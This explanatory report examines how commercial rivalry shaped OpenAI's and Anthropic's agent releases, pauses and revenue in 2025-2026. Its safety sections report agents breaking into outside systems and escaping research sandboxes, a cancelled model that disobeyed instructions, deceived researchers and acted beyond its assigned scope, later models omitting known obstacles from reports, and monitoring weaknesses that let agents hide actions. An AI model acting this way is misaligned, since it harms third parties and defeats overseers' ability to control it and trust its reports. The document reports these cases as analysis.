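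Learning from users also has commercial value, because it can help a company build a better product. The motives to learn and to profit conflict only when a company must choose between selling an agent widely and waiting for it to improve. OpenAI faced that choice with Operator. It had said it would extend access once it was confident in the agent's safety and usability at scale, and it took almost six months to build Operator into ChatGPT. This suggests that companies were quick to show their agents but slower to sell them widely.

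The earliest possible release date still depended on research. Anthropic writes that computer use took a great deal of trial and error before an initial breakthrough. Claude then learned surprisingly quickly from training on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. If Anthropic had wanted more strongly to beat OpenAI, it could have funded more attempts, but that would not have guaranteed an earlier breakthrough.

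In March 2026, Anthropic let Claude Code control a user's desktop, but it remained cautious about particular kinds of mistake despite high benchmark scores. According to *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026), the company warned that controlling the desktop took much longer and caused more errors than connecting Claude to a service directly. It also limited Claude's access to trading and cryptocurrency apps by default.

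### OpenAI pauses its training

As agents become more capable, they can go from embarrassing a company to harming people who never agreed to use them. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next four months, OpenAI alternated between holding back and moving ahead.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
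| --- | --- |
| After the July incident | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announces that Astra, an unreleased model, may have critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | Discloses the two-week pause; keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Places Astra at the Critical level and judges its safeguards sufficient |
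| 3 September | Begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Pauses training of its most capable models after another incident |
| Late September | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumes training |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI made the August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

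OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level until it worked out further protections, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune adds that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. The incident and the commitment both favoured a pause, so it is hard to tell whether either would have been enough alone. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it paused certain training after the incident to make its systems more secure.

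*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from OpenAI's pause. The company estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. Staff are now supposed to stop a model's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false. A company that cared only about its next launch would have had little reason to accept these costs and delays before a regulator or court required it to. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prevent another break-in, since businesses are unlikely to trust their accounts to agents that attack other companies.

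OpenAI continued smaller training runs and kept selling its existing models, so the pause was much less damaging than a complete halt would have been. If time horizons doubled every 89 days, METR's fastest figure, a rival that kept improving while OpenAI stood still would lengthen its models' time horizons by about 12 percent in two weeks and by almost half in seven weeks. OpenAI didn't stand still, so its actual disadvantage was probably smaller. Its decision is good evidence that a leading company can accept a short delay, but weaker evidence about whether it could withstand a long one.

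Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who called OpenAI's notice of the delay voluntary. OpenAI also decided for itself when to end the delay, relying on tests in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models were given extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the systems around them instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack about half the time, while Astra never did.

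When OpenAI asked Astra to evade monitoring, the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI released Astra anyway, with additional monitoring and restrictions on its most dangerous abilities. The public version refuses to write working attacks on software flaws, and a small group of testers got the less restricted version first. These restrictions let OpenAI sell Astra as an agent for office work and coding while withholding some of its abilities.

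### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next pause began less than three weeks after Astra's release. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

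Some of the repairs also helped other people. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had removed the underlying fault in February without recognising the danger, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

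A short pause is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because a company with no rivals would also resume once it had finished the repairs. Who checked the repairs is more revealing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for three weeks.

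A company under less pressure might have waited for outside confirmation, but OpenAI may equally have had good evidence of its own that waiting was unnecessary. Its public assurance was cautious. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

### The model OpenAI kept back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding an agent it had planned to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled an October launch. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but in internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive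 behavior*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had not met safety standards.

OpenAI's explanation was milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

These safety problems would also make an agent a poor purchase. In the earlier example where a missed failure costs 1,000 dollars, an agent has to succeed 74 percent of the time to be worth using. If misleading reports reduce the share of failures the customer finds from 80 to 60 percent, the required success rate rises to 83 percent. A company could therefore withhold such a model purely to protect its sales. The decision shows that OpenAI could resist the pressure to launch on schedule, but not that safety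 and revenue conflicted.

The replacement arrived seven weeks after the cancellation became public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which roughly measure whether a model does what people intend. But the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

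OpenAI had recently held back GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was poor communication about its work. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did somewhat worse on this problem than the company's previous release. OpenAI's published comparison was with GPT-6, so the new model may still have been a large improvement on the cancelled one. thezvi adds that tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them, so he takes a similar score as a sign that a model has got worse. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was in a test. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement, another category in its safety policy.

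The timing suggests continued commercial pressure, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI launched the model days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until 2027. But the two companies released new models so often that any launch was likely to fall near some important date for the other.

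### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

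This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affected a developer's decisions. The original promise depended on what Anthropic's models could do and how well it could control them, and the new one added how far behind its rivals were. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. That may be right, but it means the company expected its competitors' behaviour to limit its own restraint.

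Anthropic nevertheless slowed some of its work six months later, after its models broke into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Anthropic had no obvious large lead over its competitors at the time. In OpenAI's comparison from early September, GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.1 on most tests and worse on a couple.

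The new policy was therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would do after a serious incident. But the August pause covered selected kinds of training and lasted weeks, and the original pledge could have required a much larger sacrifice. An open-ended halt with a rival close behind would be a harder test, and neither company faced one in 2026.

### Amodei's call to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

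Admitting outside evaluators, the step Anthropic took alone, is also the one that puts it at the least disadvantage in a race. Evaluators may find problems that cause delays, but admitting them doesn't require a company to train more slowly than its rivals. Amodei wanted coordination for an actual slowdown. If Anthropic had thought it could slow down for long without losing ground, it would have had less need to ask others to do the same.

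Amodei may have been sincere about the danger and still have proposed something that suited his company. An agreement to slow down could make it harder for followers to overtake the leading companies. Whatever his motive, he was asking for relief from competition, which would make little sense if competition had no influence on how fast companies developed their models.

The two companies kept competing for the same customers despite the appeal. In November, two months after Altman had agreed with Amodei, Bloomberg described OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a heated battle for business users. OpenAI advertised its new agent as outperforming Anthropic's most powerful Fable model at a fraction of the cost.

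## Who adopted agents, and when the revenue came

Most of the big customers that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for in November 2026 had become big within a year. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, compared with more than 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If they came because agents had become reliable, capability gains came before the revenue. If they were paying before agents worked well, hope of savings or fear of falling behind may have mattered more. Usage data and company accounts help to distinguish these explanations, although nearly all of this evidence comes from the sellers.

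### Three groups of Codex users

In their June 2026 study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues compared people on personal plans, people whose employers had bought a business plan, and OpenAI's staff. Language models labelled the requests by task and type of user, and the researchers worked with the totals without reading anyone's messages.

| June 2026 | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
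| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of all output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" (reusable instructions) in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The token shares make agents look more widespread than they were. An agent writes plans, commands and code that its user may never read. On business plans, the figures imply that the average Codex user got about ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average active user got from ChatGPT. On personal plans, the ratio was about twenty or more. A few heavy users can therefore dominate the total. Codex produced 88.3 percent of all tokens that engineers on business plans generated, but only 26.8 percent of the average engineer's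 tokens.

The last two rows cover only people who already used Codex. Among them, personal and business users look much alike, so the two groups differed mainly in whether they used an agent at all. OpenAI's staff also worked differently, and more than a quarter of them ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week.

Using Codex is also an imperfect sign of using an agent, because about 40 percent of Codex turns called no external tool, while 22 percent of ChatGPT turns called at least one.

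### The same job at different companies

Johnston and colleagues took the gaps between the groups as evidence that capability alone does not determine adoption. The headline comparison is weak evidence for this because personal users include students and people looking for recipes, who may have no work to give a coding agent.

The figures by occupation are more convincing. The average engineer on a business plan got 26.8 percent of tokens from Codex, while OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the share at 99 percent for the company's own average engineer. For people in legal jobs, the shares were 1.9 percent on business plans and more than 85 percent at OpenAI. Occupation therefore explains little of the gap between OpenAI and its business customers.

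Price is harder to rule out, because OpenAI sets no limit on how much its staff use. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used about $2,400 worth of computation a day at the prices developers pay, or roughly $50,000 over 21 working days, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic's business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. In the break-even model, the price of one attempt hardly affected whether a task was worth delegating. But people who pay nothing can make many more attempts, each of which uses more tokens. Free use probably explains much of the difference in tokens and less of the difference in whether a lawyer uses an agent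 at all.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to value the agents highly. The same Russian report describes a survey that asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the product.

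OpenAI employees have easier access to files and were probably enthusiastic about AI before they joined. They may also get new models before customers do, in which case capability explains part of the gap.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* objects that no independent party had checked the figures, that OpenAI was preparing for a possible share sale at the time, and that the study doesn't address whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex. The last criticism is slightly unfair, because Johnston and colleagues do mention an internal campaign with training sessions. The campaign coincided with a jump in Codex's share of tokens in legal and recruiting, from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20 percent in early April, and then to about 75 percent within a month. The staff had unlimited use throughout, so a price cut can't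 explain the jump. But OpenAI also released a stronger model and an update aimed at office work that spring, so the training sessions can't explain all of it.

### Requests that would take a person a day

OpenAI gives capability more weight in its own account, writing that adoption "grew in tandem with Codex's capabilities". It counts new product features as well as stronger models among those capabilities. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI was describing a change over time, while Johnston and colleagues were comparing users at one time.

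The main evidence for OpenAI's version is that people began to ask for longer tasks. A small language model estimated how long an experienced person would need for tasks requested by 0.1 percent of personal users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

| Share of sampled users with at least one request of this length | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than one hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
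| More than eight hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

This fits the rise in time horizons, but it records what people asked for, not whether the agent succeeded. People who send more requests are also more likely to send a long one. Suppose one request in 500 would take a person over eight hours. A user who sends 10 requests a month has a 2 percent chance of sending at least one such request, and a user who sends 150 has a 26 percent chance. Heavier use could therefore produce almost all of the increase in the second row, even if the typical request didn't change.

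The estimates are rough. Johnston and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 problems from a programming contest site, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people. The estimates therefore account for about 42 percent of the variation in those times, and the test covered short puzzles rather than day-long jobs.

### New models or new apps

Codex grew fastest in early 2026, and OpenAI has measured that growth from two different launches. In March, it told Fortune that weekly users had more than tripled to 1.6 million with the release of a new model, GPT-5.3 Codex (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million, up more than six times since the launch of the desktop app. The model and the app both came out in early February.

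The graph of user growth in Johnston and colleagues' study marks the Mac app, a Windows app, the update for office work, and the opening of Codex to free and low-cost plans, which coincided with the Mac app. It doesn't mark any model releases. A reader would credit the apps and free access if they had only the graph, but the model if they had only the March announcement.

The speed of growth doesn't settle the matter. The number of users tripled in about a month, when the model, the app and free access arrived together, and then took three months to triple again. The starting point is also uncertain. Tripling to 1.6 million implies at most about 530,000 users in early February. If so, the number had grown more than ninefold by June, and "more than six times" understates the growth.

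The previous year is more informative. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), a Chinese history of the product, describes a slow start after April 2025. Codex was a command-line tool much like Claude Code, but it worked poorly on Windows, and programmers generally thought Anthropic's models were better at large projects. OpenAI treated it as a research project and gave it far less money and publicity than ChatGPT. At the beginning of 2026, Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users, despite ChatGPT's enormous audience. As with the plugins of 2023, access to customers was not enough to make a mediocre product popular. But Huxiu blames the slow start on OpenAI's neglect as well as the model, so a more determined company might have done better with the same technology.

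OpenAI's engineers are a cleaner comparison because they didn't need to wait for free access. In August 2025, the average OpenAI employee generated less than 10 percent of their tokens with Codex. By December, about two months before the Mac app launched, the average engineer there had moved most of their AI use to Codex. Better models, better internal tools or colleagues' advice could explain the shift, but the public launches in February came too late to have caused it.

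### Karpathy's December

Andrej Karpathy also dates the change to December 2025. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that he noticed that month that he was delegating 80 percent of his code to an agent and writing 20 percent himself, the reverse of his earlier split. By March he said he had hardly typed a line of code since December. His account is somewhat more credible because he had been sceptical two months before the change, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that general AI was still a decade away. But he is one unusually skilled programmer recalling rough proportions, and he was working independently, without an employer's security rules.

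Other accounts put the turning point at about the same time. Hindustan Times' *The trillion dollar race to automate our entire lives* says that Claude Code "went viral" in November, when Anthropic released a stronger model just before Thanksgiving, and spread beyond software engineers in December. Claude Code had been available for nine months by then. The product stayed broadly the same while its model improved, so this episode is the best evidence in the adoption record that a capability gain brought in users.

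This is an imperfect experiment, because Anthropic also cut the price developers paid for its Opus line by two thirds when it released that model, Claude Opus 4.5. Programmers also began boasting about their agents online, which gave others a reason to try one regardless of how much the model had improved. Fashion could have amplified the change, but it doesn't easily explain why someone who tried an agent in December was still giving it nearly all his work in March.

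### A timeline of the money

People often confuse booked revenue with annualised revenue. Booked revenue is what a company earned over a period. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so it can be far higher than booked revenue when a company is growing quickly. Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* reports that Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion. The company booked half that in the whole year.

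The prospectus figures below come from Financial Express, Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The report of Claude Code's first billion is less certain because it comes from inter.capital, an investment site.

| Period | Revenue | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic: $41 million | Prospectus |
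| 2024 | Anthropic: $386 million | Prospectus |
| First half of 2025 | Anthropic: $1.16 billion | Prospectus |
| November 2025 | Claude Code: $1 billion annualised | Investment site |
| All of 2025 | Anthropic: $4.59 billion | Prospectus |
| February 2026 | Claude Code: $2.5 billion annualised | Anthropic's statement |
| Early March 2026 | Anthropic: $19 billion annualised | Amodei's statement |
| First quarter of 2026 | Anthropic: $4.7 billion | Prospectus |
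| Second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic: $11.6 billion | Prospectus |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic: $16.8 billion | Press reports |
| Late 2026 | OpenAI: about $10 billion a quarter | Its finance chief |
| End of 2026 | Anthropic: over $100 billion annualised | Forecast from unnamed sources |

Codex is missing because OpenAI declined to disclose Codex's revenue. OpenAI's total revenue is little help because it includes subscriptions from more than 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In December, OpenAI added "dots", agents that act without waiting for a prompt, to its $20 plan, so a subscriber's payment now covers both conversation and agents.

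The $100 billion forecast deserves some caution, because sales would have had to accelerate sharply in the final months to reach it. Anthropic's run rate was more than $65 billion at the end of July, and its reported third-quarter revenue works out to $67 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast before it sold a coding agent. It multiplied by 9.4 in 2024 and by 11.9 in 2025, the year Claude Code appeared. But such a rate is much harder for a bigger company to sustain, and Anthropic added $4.2 billion in revenue in 2025, compared with $345 million in 2024.

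Claude Code's $2.5 billion was between 13 and 19 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026. Amodei said that it rose by $6 billion that month, which would take the company's total from about $13 billion to about $19 billion. Claude Code's share excludes agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Cursor, a coding tool that lets users choose between several companies' models, had passed $2 billion in annualised revenue by March. Cursor paid some of that money to Anthropic and its rivals, so adding its sales to Claude Code's would count some revenue twice.

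Usage-based sales made up 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Customers who pay by usage pay for failed attempts too, so an agent that needs three tries can bring in more revenue than one that needs a single try. Better models can reduce revenue. According to the prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. At that rate, customers would have to delegate two thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same.

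### Investors first, customers later

Customers covered only a small part of Anthropic's costs while it was developing its first agents. The prospectus gives operating losses of $2.98 billion for 2024, $8.06 billion for 2025 and $693 million for the first half of 2026. Combined with the revenue figures, these losses imply that customers paid for about 11 percent of operating expenses in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 96 percent in the first half of 2026.

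Investors therefore put in their money before agents were usable, and most of the revenue from customers came later. The expectation of revenue could still have made the first agents possible, because investors had to cover nearly nine tenths of Anthropic's expenses in 2024. But they were also backing a chatbot company, and the accounts don't show which product they expected to bring in the revenue.

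By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion but used up only about $9.4 billion since its founding, according to a SemiAnalysis calculation quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Most of the money investors have committed to Anthropic therefore cannot explain agents that already exist, because it remains unspent.

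Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, started it as a side project in the autumn of 2024. He told The Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, that he built it for himself. That supports the view that someone would have built the agent loop without a commercial incentive. But he was an Anthropic employee with access to a model that investors had paid for, and the company's later decision to sell the tool was commercial.

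Investors also paid for some of the adoption. In March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged heavy users far less than their agents cost to run. A $200 monthly plan covered about $1,000 worth of use. User counts from early 2026 are therefore a poor measure of how many people would have paid full price. The low prices are also strong evidence of competition, since a company without rivals would have little reason to sell at such a loss.

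Later in the year, revenue seems to have depended on how a model compared with its rivals. Anthropic's sales grew by 147 percent from the first quarter to the second, then by 45 percent from the second to the third. thezvi mostly attributes the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and similar products was approaching saturation. The well-received Opus 5.5 should revive growth in the final quarter if thezvi is right, but do much less if most willing buyers already had an agent.

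### Buying agents and gaining from them

The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, but that doesn't show what they gained from its agents. The Next Web points out that Johnston and colleagues present no data on whether agents improved the quality of people's work or reduced the total time it took.

Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues in which workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that the number or mix of their tasks changed. The experiment did not involve coding agents, so the result may not apply to them.

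Johnston and colleagues also cite research by Demirer and colleagues, which found that large gains on single tasks may not fully carry through to final output, because the work people do afterwards remains a bottleneck. The Next Web reports a similar warning that, in software, checking, testing and deployment may take up the time saved by faster coding.

These bottlenecks may be temporary. Johnston and colleagues cite the economic historian Paul David's account of how factories adopted electric power. Factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came only after they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the floor, which took decades. Johnston and colleagues think the adjustment to agents could be quicker, because reorganising work costs a company less than rebuilding a factory. If agents follow the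 same pattern, they could be very capable and still bring only small gains at first.

They would also be compatible with agents that were still poor at most jobs outside programming. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests this on 240 paid freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and pass it if a reasonable client would accept it.

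The best agent in the first results, from the start-up Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects (six of 240). Many failures were basic, such as damaged files or videos that were much too short. The test is hard for language models because much of it involves pictures, sound and three-dimensional design. It excludes projects that require talking to the client. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind Claude Code's popularity that winter, later scored 3.75 percent (nine projects). The three-project difference could easily be chance.

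Both scores describe the agents on sale when Claude Code reached its first billion dollars in annualised revenue and Karpathy stopped writing code. The same model that took over most of his programming could complete almost none of the other freelance work. Customers had begun to pay for agents in programming, the one large market where agents already worked. Agents have improved greatly since, so neither score describes those of late 2026.

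In January 2026, Anthropic tested demand for agents in work other than coding by releasing a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks. According to Anthropic's prospectus, adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage, though Cowork had a stronger model and Anthropic had many more existing customers by then. But spending by business users who don't write code averaged less than $75 a month, which suggests that most of them were still trying agents out or using them for small jobs.
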